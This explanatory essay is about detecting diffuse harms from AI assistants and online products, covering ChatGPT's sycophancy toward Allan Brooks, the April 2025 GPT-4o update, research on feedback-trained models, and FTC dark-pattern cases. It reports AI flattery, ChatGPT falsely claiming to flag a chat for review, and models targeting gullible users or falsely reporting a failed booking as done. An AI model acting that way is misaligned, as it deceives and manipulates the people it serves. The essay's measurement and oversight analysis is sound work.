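In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had made a great mathematical discovery and that the fate of the world depended on him. The exchange took some 300 hours, and Brooks broke free of these beliefs after about three weeks with help from Google's Gemini, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* (Nolan, 2025). The harm was far more severe than that of a slightly biased shopping assistant, but the case shows what happens when someone adds up labels over one user's history.

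Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the transcript with Brooks's permission and described it in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). He analyzed it with graders that OpenAI had developed and published as part of its research with MIT. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique.

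Many of those messages would seem acceptable on their own, but near-constant agreement over a million words is much harder to explain innocently, especially when the user claims to be saving the world. Still, the percentages would be more informative if compared with the same graders' results for ordinary users. If ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly in 80% of its messages to everyone, 85% for Brooks would show a general problem rather than one specific to his conversations.

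Adding up labels is also useful only if someone acts on the total. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had graders that could detect the excessive validation, but that their results were not connected to the rest of its safety process. It is not clear whether OpenAI was running the published graders on live conversations at the time. OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the assistant responds to people in distress.

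Complaints didn't work either. ChatGPT told Brooks it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it could not do. Adler recounts that when Brooks wrote to the support team about the psychological harm, they replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him.

### Two hundred conversations below the threshold

The same kind of sum can reveal a much weaker pattern. Suppose a grader scores each conversation from 0 to 10 for excessive validation, and the company reviews any that score 7 or more. Ordinary conversations average 3, with a standard deviation of 1. Over a year, the woman with the sister has 200 conversations that average 3.4, but none scores above 6, so the company doesn't review any of them.

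If her conversations were ordinary and independent, her scores would total about 600, with a standard deviation of about 14 (the standard deviation of a single score times the square root of 200). Her actual total is 680, which is 5.7 standard deviations higher than expected.

The company need not wait until the end of the year. It can use the cumulative-sum chart described earlier, with an allowance of 0.2, so that each conversation adds its score minus 3.2 to a running total that can't fall below zero. The alarm goes off at 20. Her year might look roughly like this:

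| Conversations | Average score | Highest score | Running total at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 3.4 | 6 | 10 |
| 51–100 | 3.3 | 5 | 15 |
| 101–150 | 3.5 | 6 | 30 |
| 151–200 | 3.4 | 6 | 40 |

The total passes 20 at around conversation 117. With these settings, an ordinary user would set off a false alarm about once in 60,000 conversations, so a million ordinary users with 200 conversations each a year would produce about 3,300 false alarms annually.

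The baseline is a bigger problem than chance. The average of 3 comes from all conversations, including those about spreadsheets, but she mostly talks about her family. If conversations about family quarrels average 3.5, hers are slightly less validating than usual, and the alarm only reflects her choice of subject. The company could compare her with other people who discuss quarrels, but if the assistant flatters all of them, it would miss the flattery. To check for this, the company could send a sample of her messages to a neutral version of the assistant and score both sets of replies, as in the paired tests described earlier.

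### What the text can't show

Logs have no control group, and users decide how they use an assistant and what they talk about, so comparisons between conversations can mislead. In a preliminary set of about 399,000 ChatGPT conversations, Phang and colleagues found that most of the emotional labels were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. But the accompanying trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, showed no clear sign that talking aloud makes people more emotional with ChatGPT. The difference in the logs probably arose because people who want an emotional conversation choose voice.

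Much of the harm happens outside the conversation. Someone who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote may never mention it to Claude, and someone who has adopted a false belief has no reason to complain. In Sharma and colleagues' study, most users who showed signs of actual reality distortion expressed continued belief rather than regret. The study found no distorted value judgements in the ordinary logs, but this is therefore weak evidence that there were none. The researchers think all their figures for actual distortion are probably lower bounds.

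Estimating a user's state of mind from her messages doesn't solve this. Mitchell and colleagues caution that, without proper validation, models that infer psychological scores from text are only weak approximations that apply to a particular context. A grader might read three weeks of short, flat messages as a sign of depression when the user was typing on her phone at work.

### Donated logs

Anthropic and OpenAI hold the conversation logs, and both of these studies relied on the companies' own staff. Both teams published their graders' instructions, so outsiders can apply the same labels, but only to conversations they can get. Some researchers therefore ask users to donate their conversations.

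*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) uses logs from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm from using a chatbot, according to them or their families. Some answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation that removed identifying details before sharing their logs. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

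An automated grader labeled more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient. On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or it may tend to come up in conversations that were going to be long anyway.

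A sample of single conversations could easily miss such a history. Each person averaged about 250 conversations and 20,600 messages, but half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer. A reviewer who picked one at random would often get a short exchange with little sign of the rest.

The grader agreed with the majority of human readers 77.9% of the time on a test set of 560 messages. Its reliability varied a lot between labels, and it did barely better than chance at judging whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities. For the most sensitive labels, two researchers read every message the grader had flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages as expressing suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of 133 as expressing violent ones. A company that relied on the grader alone would have overstated the number of messages expressing violent thoughts by more than half, leaving aside any the grader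 missed.

Donated logs can't show how common delusions are. Moore and colleagues sought out people who believed a chatbot had harmed them, and excluded logs with no sign of delusion. They had no comparison group, and they stress that many of the behaviours they counted also occur in harmless conversations. People who are only slightly harmed are the least likely to volunteer, because they may not know they were harmed.

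Logs donated by a random sample of users who also regularly answered questions about their lives would be more useful for detecting diffuse harm. Mitchell and colleagues call for roughly this kind of data, which pairs conversations with outcomes. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful incidents with independent researchers, as well as borderline cases that led to no reported harm. The borderline cases could help researchers identify which early signs usually don't lead to harm.

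Donation also raises a privacy problem. The woman can agree to share her year of conversations, but they are full of details about her sister, who hasn't agreed. Moore and colleagues removed identifying details from their logs and still decided not to publish them in full.

### The privacy cost of following one person

The linked record that reveals slow harm is sensitive even without the text of the conversations. A year of labels such as "lonely" or "dependent" attached to a user's account could embarrass the user if it leaked. A company could also use the record to identify who would find it hardest to leave. Deleting old conversations reduces this risk but makes slow changes harder to see. Sharma and colleagues ran into this problem and had to use rated conversations to study a trend.

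Companies can compromise by storing less data. Phang and colleagues kept labels but no conversation text. A cumulative-sum chart requires even less, because the company can add each conversation's score to a running total and then discard the score, so it stores only one number per user. That number still reveals something about the user, but much less than a record of her worst conversations would.

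A single number can't distinguish flattery from a harmless choice of subject, so someone has to read the conversations after an alarm. The company can't do this if it has deleted them. If it has kept them, each of the 3,300 false alarms could lead to a stranger reading a user's private conversations for no good reason. Moore and colleagues suggest that crisis responders could review flagged chats and step in directly, which may be justified when someone's life is at risk. For a slight excess of agreement, it would make more sense for the company to tell the user the result and ask whether she wants anyone to read her conversations.

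## Company metrics and long-running product experiments

Logs have no control group, but a company can create one whenever it changes its assistant. In an A/B test, it gives the new version to a small random group of users and keeps a similar group on the old one. It then compares the groups, usually on measures it already records, such as ratings, minutes of use and the share of users who come back. The method is the same as in the trials described earlier, except that the users haven't volunteered and often don't know they are taking part.

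Most tests of a new version last days or weeks. If the new version does better, the company gives it to everyone and has no users left on the old version for comparison. It can avoid this by keeping a holdout group, perhaps 1% of users, on the old version for a year or more. If complaints about wasted evenings then rise in both groups, something other than the new version is probably responsible.

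Without a holdout group, a short test can favour the worse version. Suppose a new version of an assistant ends its replies with teasing questions. In the first week, curious users send more messages and give more thumbs-up ratings, so the company ends the test and releases the new version. By the fourth month, some users resent the questions and others regularly stay up later than they meant to.

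### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In the last stage of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data.

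Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. As a hypothetical example, suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of 10% and the main signal has the rest, the frank reply scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.72. If approval has a weight of 30%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.76 to 0.71. The two replies score the same at 20%. Starting from 10%, two changes that each add 6 percentage points would therefore be harmless separately, but together they would raise the weight to 22% and favor the flattering reply.

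OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm that a malicious user could do, plus subjects such as suicide and health | No specific test for sycophancy |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
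| Expert testers | Hands-on conversations | Some felt that the model was slightly off |

None of the testers explicitly reported sycophancy, but some were concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the favourable metrics and decided to release the update. The release began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see problems with the model's behaviour. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

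The A/B test measured whether users liked the model, and they did, as one would expect from the later trials in which people preferred a sycophantic assistant. The harmful change therefore passed an aggregate metric. Comparing the rate of unwarranted agreement between the old and new versions would probably have revealed the change, so averaging was not the problem. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its release process.

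The testers noticed something that no metric measured, which is a good argument for letting people talk to a model at length before its release. But it is hard to say how much weight their unease deserves, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel that a harmless update is slightly off. If they feel that way about half of all updates, blocking every one of them would probably block many harmless updates.

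The update was also fairly easy to notice once it was public. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier account of the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If one in 100,000 of them had complained, the company would have received 5,000 complaints. A version that flattered users a tenth as much might have passed the same checks and gone unnoticed.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned an early-testing phase for volunteers and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. These were sensible changes, but neither account defines long-term satisfaction or gives any figures from the A/B test. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much behaviour would now have to worsen to block a release. OpenAI's March 2026 update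 against teaser-style phrasing suggests that some unwanted habits still reach the public.

### Training on approval can single out a few users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had warned about training on users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the user told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as drugs or theft. Most simulated users approved of sound advice, but a minority, whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, approved when it encouraged them to give in.

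Even when only 2% of users belonged to this minority, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Nobody had told it to target these users, but targeting them earned the highest average rating.

Invented ratings can illustrate the incentive. Suppose the susceptible 2% approve of sound advice 40% of the time and of encouragement 90% of the time, while everyone else approves of sound advice 70% of the time and of encouragement 20% of the time.

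| How the model behaves | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 21.4% |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 69.4% |
| Encourages only the susceptible 2% | 70.4% |

In an A/B test, the targeted version would appear to be one point better. By the formula given earlier, about 33,000 ratings per version would usually make that difference statistically significant, and a large company could collect them quickly. Collecting more ratings would only make the company more confident that the targeted version is better, when it is actually the wrong choice.

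Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not reliably reveal the problem either. The trained models often scored much the same as before training, and the difference disappeared when only 2% of users were susceptible. Adding examples of safe behaviour, up to three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful encouragement.

Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in one task it made the harm harder to notice. The chatbot was supposed to book a trip using a tool that always failed. Without the filter, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Filtering the data led it to talk the user out of travelling instead, for example by mentioning the weather. A user would eventually discover a false booking, but might never suspect the remark about the weather.

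These results show what training on approval can produce, but they do not show what it has produced in any real product. The users were simulated, the largest model had 27 billion parameters, and the researchers chose situations in which bad replies would earn approval. In Anthropic's more recent study of Claude, real users rated potentially distorting conversations favourably, which suggests that real ratings also create this incentive. However, the study did not test whether Claude had learned to treat susceptible people differently.

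A paired test can check for targeting directly by comparing two accounts whose histories differ only in how dependent the user seems. Outsiders have to guess which signs of dependence matter, but the company can test the model on the kinds of conversations it was trained on.

### Separating a learned change from an immediate one

A long A/B test shows the total effect of a change but not how much of it comes from users changing their habits. Google faced this problem with search ads. When its search page shows more ads, people immediately click on more of them, but if the ads are poor, people gradually learn to ignore them, which advertisers call ad blindness. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that Google couldn't isolate this learned effect by tracking the total over time. The immediate effect varied with the season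 and with other changes to the search engine, and this variation could be larger than the learned effect. Statistical adjustments did not solve the problem, so the researchers changed the design of the experiment.

Companies' simplest method for measuring changes in users' habits is to end a long test by giving both groups the same version. If the groups were alike at the start, any difference that remains comes from what they experienced before the switch. But the company learns nothing about habits until the test is over, which may take months.

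The other method gives results while the experiment is still running. One group uses the new version every day. A second group, made up of different people each day, is drawn at random from those who normally use the old version and uses the new one for that day. Both groups use the same version on any given day, so a difference between them reflects what the first group has learned from long exposure.

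Applied to an assistant that asks teasing questions, the results after two months might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Group | Version today | Usual version | Minutes of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Old | Old | 10.0 |
| New people each day | New | Old | 11.5 |
| Same people throughout | New | New | 12.4 |

The teasing questions immediately add 1.5 minutes of use, and two months of exposure add another 0.9. If the last group had used the assistant for only 10.4 minutes, the learned effect would be −1.1 minutes, meaning that people had largely learned to ignore the questions. In either case, the immediate and learned effects are more informative than their total alone.

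An assistant with a memory complicates this, because after two months it has also learned about the user, perhaps including which questions keep her talking. The company could separate the effect of her habits from the effect of its memory by clearing the memory for some people in each group, preferably with their permission.

Google applied the method to ten changes in the number and ranking of ads. People's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, fast at first and then slower. In symbols, the total effect after time t is approximately:

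effect(t) = immediate effect + learned effect × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here τ (tau) is the time in which about 63% of the learning takes place. Suppose a change immediately raises a measure of benefit by 2%, the learned effect eventually reaches −5%, and τ is three months. After two weeks the total effect is +1.3%, so the change looks beneficial in a short test. The total falls to zero in just under seven weeks and to −2.9% after a year.

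Google's long-term ad studies usually lasted about three months each. Their findings led the company to halve the number of ads on its mobile search page over two years, which benefited both users and the business. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that ad blindness depended on the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked on. Google could therefore use short-term measures of quality to predict long-term effects without running a new three-month study for every change. Developers of AI assistants would need long studies showing which early signs predict later harm before they could use a similar shortcut.

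Google measured learning only as an average over many users, so its curves could hide a few people who clicked more and more.

### Twenty-one months of advertising on Pandora

Even a three-month experiment can be too short. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with almost 35 million listeners to Pandora, an internet radio service. From June 2014 to April 2016, Pandora kept 10% of its listeners on its usual ad schedule and randomly assigned another 9% to nine schedules that varied the number of breaks per hour and ads per break. New listeners joined the groups at random as they signed up.

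| Group | Ads heard per hour | Hours listened, final month | Days active, final month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest ads | 2.7 | +1.8% | +1.7% |
| Usual schedule | 3.6 | Baseline | Baseline |
| Most ads | 5.0 | −2.9% | −2.6% |

Across all the groups, each extra ad per hour reduced listening by about 2.1%. The effect grew for a year and mostly levelled off after 12 to 15 months. A test of one or two months could have underestimated it by a factor of three.

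Even an experiment this large had some noise. One of the nine schedules was identical to the usual one, but listeners assigned to it were active on 0.29% fewer days in the final month than the control group. That difference is about two standard errors, and chance would produce one that large in roughly one of 27 such comparisons. The heaviest schedule had much larger effects.

Most of the lost listening came from people using Pandora on fewer days or not at all, and only about 18% came from shorter listening on the days they used it. A survey of current listeners would miss those who had left.

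The slow response to ads suggests that the assistant trials described earlier, the longest of which lasted eight weeks, may have been too short to show the full effects. The effects of flattery wouldn't necessarily triple too, because people may adapt to flattery faster or slower than to ads. Different effects of the same change can also take different times to appear. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, in which the effect on listening took over a year to stabilise, while the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months.

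The subscription results also show why a company might not act on what it learns. More ads led more people to pay $4.99 a month for the ad-free version, so irritating listeners helped sell subscriptions. The later study calculated that redistributing ads among users could raise subscription profits by 7% without reducing ad profits, while leaving consumers about 2% worse off on average. An experiment that measures a harm can therefore also help a company find the users it would profit most from harming.

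The ads drove some people away, so their annoyance eventually showed up in Pandora's ordinary usage figures. Flattery and teasing questions, by contrast, may keep people using an assistant for longer. A company that counts the extra time as a success would not detect the harm with a holdout group, however long the experiment lasts, unless it also measured something users themselves care about.

### Instagram's two pictures of bad experiences

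One way to detect small, diffuse harms is to ask users about them. Arturo Bejar led user-safety work at Facebook, now called Meta, until 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant on well-being at Instagram, which Meta owns. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), his statement to a US Senate subcommittee, he described survey results he had given Meta's leaders in 2021. In the surveys, 51% of users said they had had a negative experience on Instagram in the past week. Only 1% of those users reported the content, and only 2% of those who reported it got it taken down.

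For every million users, that means 510,000 have a bad experience, 5,100 report it and about 100 get the content removed. A company that relied on reports would learn of only one in 100 affected users, or about one in 5,000 if it counted removals instead.

Meta's published figures gave a very different impression. Its measure of prevalence was the share of all views that were of rule-breaking content. The State of Tennessee's *Civil Enforcement Complaint* against Meta compares this measure with an internal survey from about the same time:

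| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Views of content that broke the rules on bullying and harassment | 0.05–0.06% |
| Users who saw bullying in the past week | 28.3% |
| Users who were the target of bullying in the past week | 8.1% |
| Users who received unwanted advances in the past week | 11.9% |
| Users aged 13–15 who received unwanted advances in the past week | 13.0% |

Tennessee argues that the published measure misled the public, because most bullying on Instagram doesn't break Meta's rules. Meta has rejected similar claims by other states. A New Mexico jury found Meta liable in 2026 for misleading consumers about risks to children, and the company planned to appeal, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*.

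Part of the gap between the two measures is arithmetic. If 0.055% of views are of posts that break the rules and a user sees 600 posts a week, she has a 28% chance of seeing at least one such post, assuming the views are independent. The two figures for seeing bullying could therefore both be right even if every user defined bullying as Meta does. A rate per view looks reassuringly low mainly because people see so many posts, and an assistant's rate per reply would look low for the same reason.

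Bejar's earlier work at Facebook shows why definitions still matter. Well over 90% of the problems people reported did not technically break the company's rules. In half of the cases teenagers flagged as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to the staff who examined it. The staff may have lacked the context that made it hurtful, such as an old joke between classmates. Someone who reads an assistant's replies without knowing the user has the same difficulty.

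The surveys have their own weaknesses. Meta's researchers first estimated that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted advances in the past week, and later revised this to 13%. The lower figure is still alarming, but such a large revision means the measure needs careful checking. Without a control group, the survey also can't show how many of these users would have received unwanted advances anyway, at school or on another app.

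Bejar proposes continuously surveying a random sample of users and requiring companies to publish the results every quarter. At the same Senate hearing, he recommended asking teenagers whether they had received an unwanted sexual advance in the last seven days, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Questions Facebook Whistleblower During Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing*. He argues that Meta assigns staff and sets priorities based on what it measures, so harms it doesn't measure get little attention. In August 2026, he told a federal jury that the company had designed its products around how often and how long people used them (Ortutay, 2026, *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*).

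Better questions can also produce more answers. When Facebook first offered teenagers a series of questions for dealing with bullying, 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds completed it. After the team rewrote the options with teenagers' help and covered more kinds of problem, 82% did, even though the new version had more steps. An assistant's provider could similarly replace the thumbs-down button with options such as "it kept me talking" or "it just agreed with me".

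A provider could combine such a survey with a holdout group. Each month, it would ask random users of both versions whether the assistant had kept them talking longer than they wanted. If 10% of the holdout group said yes, detecting a rise to 11% among the other users would take about 14,700 answers from each group. At a response rate of 5%, the provider would have to ask about 295,000 people in each group, which is feasible for a service with hundreds of millions of users. It should also ask people who have stopped using the assistant.

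The survey would not reveal a bias towards one shop if users hadn't noticed it. To detect that bias, the company would have to compare which products the two groups bought and what they paid for equivalent items.

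## What dark-pattern enforcement cases prove and how

Companies rarely publish the results of their surveys and experiments, but a regulator that suspects a company of breaking the law can demand them. Enforcement cases are therefore one of the few ways outsiders can learn what a company knew about small harms to its customers. But a complaint contains one side's allegations, and many cases settle before a court decides whether they are true.

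### When a small loss counts as substantial

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1980) set out its test for unfair business practices in a letter to two senators. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. According to a 2003 FTC speech, the agency had alarmed Congress in the 1970s by using its power against whatever it saw as violating "public policy". Congress wrote the narrower test into law in 1994, and it is now section 45(n) of title 15 of the U.S. Code (2018).

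The letter rules out action over trivial harms, but a footnote adds that an injury can be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people". An assistant's tilt towards a favoured shop could qualify. In the earlier example, the tilt gave each user two extra recommendations of the shop a year. If each extra recommendation cost the user $2, a million users would lose $4 each, or $4 million in total. They could hardly have avoided the loss, because they can't see the tilt, and the FTC accepts that hiring experts to test every product would be too expensive for most people. The company's best defence would probably be that commissions from the shop keep the assistant free, and the FTC would have to weigh that benefit against the $4 million.

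Flattery is much harder to challenge under the test. The FTC's letter says that substantial injury mostly involves money or risks to health and safety, and that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. It leaves room for an extreme case with a clearly demonstrated tangible injury, which it compares to the ban on debt collectors' harassing late-night calls. Enjoying lunch with one's sister slightly less falls far short of that standard. A companion app that singled out its loneliest users might come closer to meeting the test, because the letter also covers undue influence over highly susceptible people, such as cancer patients who see advertisements for fraudulent cures.

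The FTC can often bring a case without showing how much anyone lost. The same law bans deceptive practices, and to prove deception the agency has to show that a company was likely to mislead people about something that mattered to their choice. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) sets more specific rules for online subscriptions. A seller has to disclose the terms before taking billing details, get the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

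### How people joined and left Amazon Prime

In its *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023), the FTC accused Amazon of enrolling millions of people in Prime, its paid delivery and streaming subscription, without their consent, and of deliberately making Prime hard to cancel.

Most of the alleged trickery took place at the checkout. A page interrupted the purchase with a large orange button that read, in one version, "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Pressing it started a free trial of Prime, even if the shopper then abandoned the purchase, and the trial turned into a paid subscription. To refuse, the shopper had to find a smaller blue link that read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The monthly price was in small print at the bottom of the page. Another version of the checkout preselected a delivery option that included Prime, and the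 payment page that followed didn't mention the subscription.

Joining took one or two clicks. Leaving took at least six on a computer, through a process that Amazon named "Iliad" and used in the United States from 2016 until about April 2023:

| Click | What came next |
|---|---|
| "Prime Membership", the eleventh link in a column of the account menu | The main Prime page |
| "Manage Membership" | A menu with "End Membership" in last place |
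| "End Membership" | A review of the customer's "journey with Prime", with links to shopping and films |
| "Continue to Cancel" | Offers of other payment plans and a warning about lost benefits |
| "Continue to Cancel" | Five options, including a pause and a later end date |
| "End Now" | The end of the membership |

Many of the other links and buttons on the last three pages took the customer out of the cancellation process without ending her membership. Canceling on a phone took eight pages and at least eight clicks.

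Mills and colleagues' auditor also needed six clicks to leave Prime, so an outsider could establish this part of the case without special powers. The number of clicks alone is weak evidence of harm. Daniel Castro of the American think tank ITIF (2023) called the complaint "weak tea" because its main evidence was that leaving took four more clicks than joining. Six clicks might take a minute, and a customer who reads about her benefits while cancelling may sincerely decide to stay.

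### What Amazon's own records added

The FTC had more than a count of clicks, because it had obtained Amazon's surveys, memos and test results. Each kind of record supports the allegations, but each also has an innocent explanation that could account for part of it:

| Evidence the FTC cited | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Some people who cancelled told Amazon they had not meant to sign up | They joined by mistake | They forgot that they had agreed |
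| Amazon estimated in 2020 how many subscribers were unaware of their subscription | Many mistakes never led to a complaint | The estimate depends on which five signs Amazon used |
| Some people started to cancel, did not finish and used no Prime services for the next 30 days | The process stopped them without persuading them | They were keeping Prime for later |
| Subscriptions fell when Amazon made the sign-up page clearer | The unclear page enrolled people who did not want Prime | The clearer page put off some people who did |

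The public version of the complaint hides nearly all the figures, so outsiders can't tell how large these groups were.

The third row is particularly useful for detecting sludge. Amazon judged Iliad by how many cancellations it prevented, and Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* cites leaked documents, first reported by Insider, in which cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced it. That figure combines customers whom the pages persuaded with customers who gave up or got lost. Checking whether customers used Prime afterwards helps to separate the two groups, because someone who had decided to keep it would probably have used it. An Amazon working group also found that some customers left the process early because they thought they had already cancelled.

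The experiments are the most direct evidence about sign-ups. In 2018, a team at Amazon showed a small segment of shoppers a revised page with a more visible price, a button that read "Start your 30-day FREE trial" and a link that read "No Thanks". Sign-ups fell, and the Prime division ended the project. In 2019, according to the FTC, a senior executive told the division to improve the page only "while not hurting signups". In September 2020, Amazon introduced several of the clearer designs in the United States. Subscriptions fell again, and in December the responsible executives decided to restore the old version.

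Suppose that in such a test, 5,000 of 100,000 randomly chosen shoppers join from the old page, and 4,500 of another 100,000 join from the clearer one. The old page produced 500 extra members, a tenth of everyone who joined from it. Some of the 500 may have understood the offer and found "free shipping" more tempting than "free trial". If 300 of them never used Prime and later told Amazon that they hadn't meant to join, it would be hard to argue that the clearer page had merely put off willing customers. The FTC's case was persuasive largely because it combined several weak measures with different weaknesses.

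The records also show why Amazon didn't fix the problem despite the evidence. The company judged its Prime division largely by the number of subscribers, and a separate design group partly by how many customer "frustrations" it eliminated. Measuring the harm accurately had let Amazon estimate what stopping it would cost, and the main question at a 2018 meeting was how many sign-ups the company was willing to lose to prevent unintended ones.

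### What the court decided and what it left open

Very little of this reached a verdict. Eight days before the settlement, Judge John Chun ruled on the parts of the case that he thought a reasonable jury could decide only one way. He found that ROSCA applies to Prime and that Amazon had broken it by taking billing details before disclosing all the terms. The FTC proved the violation with images of Amazon's own pages, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Violated Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, Judge Rules*. The order of the pages was enough, so the FTC didn't need to show that anyone had lost money.

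Courthouse News' *Judge deals Amazon costly defeat ahead of FTC trial* (2025) reports that the judge left the jury to decide whether cancelling was "simple", with competing evidence about both the process and the word's legal meaning. Amazon pointed out that customers could also cancel through customer service or online chat. The trial began on September 22, 2025, and the two sides settled on its fourth day, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025), so no jury decided whether the Iliad cancellation process was illegal or how many people had joined by mistake. Amazon said that it and its executives "have always followed the law" (Smith, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*, 2025).

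Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million consumers, so the refunds average about $43 each. The $2.5 billion total is a tenth of Prime's annual subscription revenue, based on the figure in the complaint. The parties negotiated the total, so it is only a rough guide to the size of the harm.

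The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) requires Amazon to give customers a clear way to decline Prime and to let them cancel by the same medium they used to join. Amazon neither admits nor denies the allegations in the settlement. The order lasts ten years for the company and three years for two of its executives.

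The order uses people's behaviour as a proxy for their intent, because nobody could ask 35 million people what they had intended. Those who joined through one of the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period got their fees back automatically, up to $51. People who used up to ten benefits could file a claim. Fox 29's *Amazon refund settlement* reports that Amazon expected to pay those claims in late 2026.

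Like an automated grader, this rule produces both false positives and false negatives. Someone who knowingly joined to watch one film and then forgot about the membership gets a refund, while someone who joined by mistake but had eleven parcels delivered through Prime gets nothing, even if she would happily have waited for the slower free delivery.

### Complaints, obstruction and A/B tests

Three smaller FTC settlements from 2022 each relied mainly on a different kind of proof. None of them tested the evidence at trial.

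Epic Games, which makes the video game *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million. The FTC alleged that players could buy items by pressing a single button, sometimes by accident while the game was loading, and that Epic had received more than a million complaints about unwanted charges. After that many complaints, it is hard for a company to claim it didn't know about the problem. *Fortnite* had more than 400 million registered users, so there was about one complaint for every 400 users, but complaints are a poor measure of prevalence because some people complain repeatedly and others never notice the charge.

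In the case against Vonage, an internet telephone company that agreed to pay $100 million, the proof was how hard the company made it to cancel. People could sign up online but had to speak to an agent to cancel. The FTC alleged that the company made the phone number hard to find, limited the agents' hours and kept charging some customers who had asked to leave. An investigator can confirm much of this by trying to cancel, as in a sludge audit, but needs the company's billing records to find out how many people kept paying.

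The case against Credit Karma, a personal finance company that paid $3 million, is the closest to an assistant slanting its wording. The company told users they were "pre-approved" for credit cards, and its own A/B tests had shown that this attracted more clicks than telling them they had "excellent" odds. According to the FTC, almost a third of those who applied for such offers were turned down. The tests showed that the phrase changed what people did, but companies routinely test wording for legitimate reasons, so the case would have been much weaker without the rejections, which showed that the phrase misled people. The rejections alone would also have been much weaker evidence, since banks reject applicants for many reasons.

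### Uber and the cancellation rule

The FTC's case against Uber is still undecided. Levine (2026), in *Uber One Class Action and FTC Lawsuit Over Sign-Ups*, reports that the agency sued in April 2025 over Uber One, a membership that costs up to $9.99 a month, and that 21 states and the District of Columbia later joined. The plaintiffs allege that Uber charged people without their consent and that cancelling could take as many as 23 screens and 32 actions. Uber denies wrongdoing and says most people can now cancel in 20 seconds or less. The trial is due to start on September 20, 2027.

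Both descriptions of the cancellation process could be true, because the FTC's figure is a maximum from an earlier period, while Uber's describes most people now. As in a sludge audit, the spread of cancellation times would be more informative than either figure. Uber's records contain this information, but the FTC has had difficulty getting them. Law360's *Judge Pans Uber's 'Nonstop' Discovery Violation In FTC Fight* reports that a judge refused in June 2026 to give Uber more time to hand over data it had owed since April 10.

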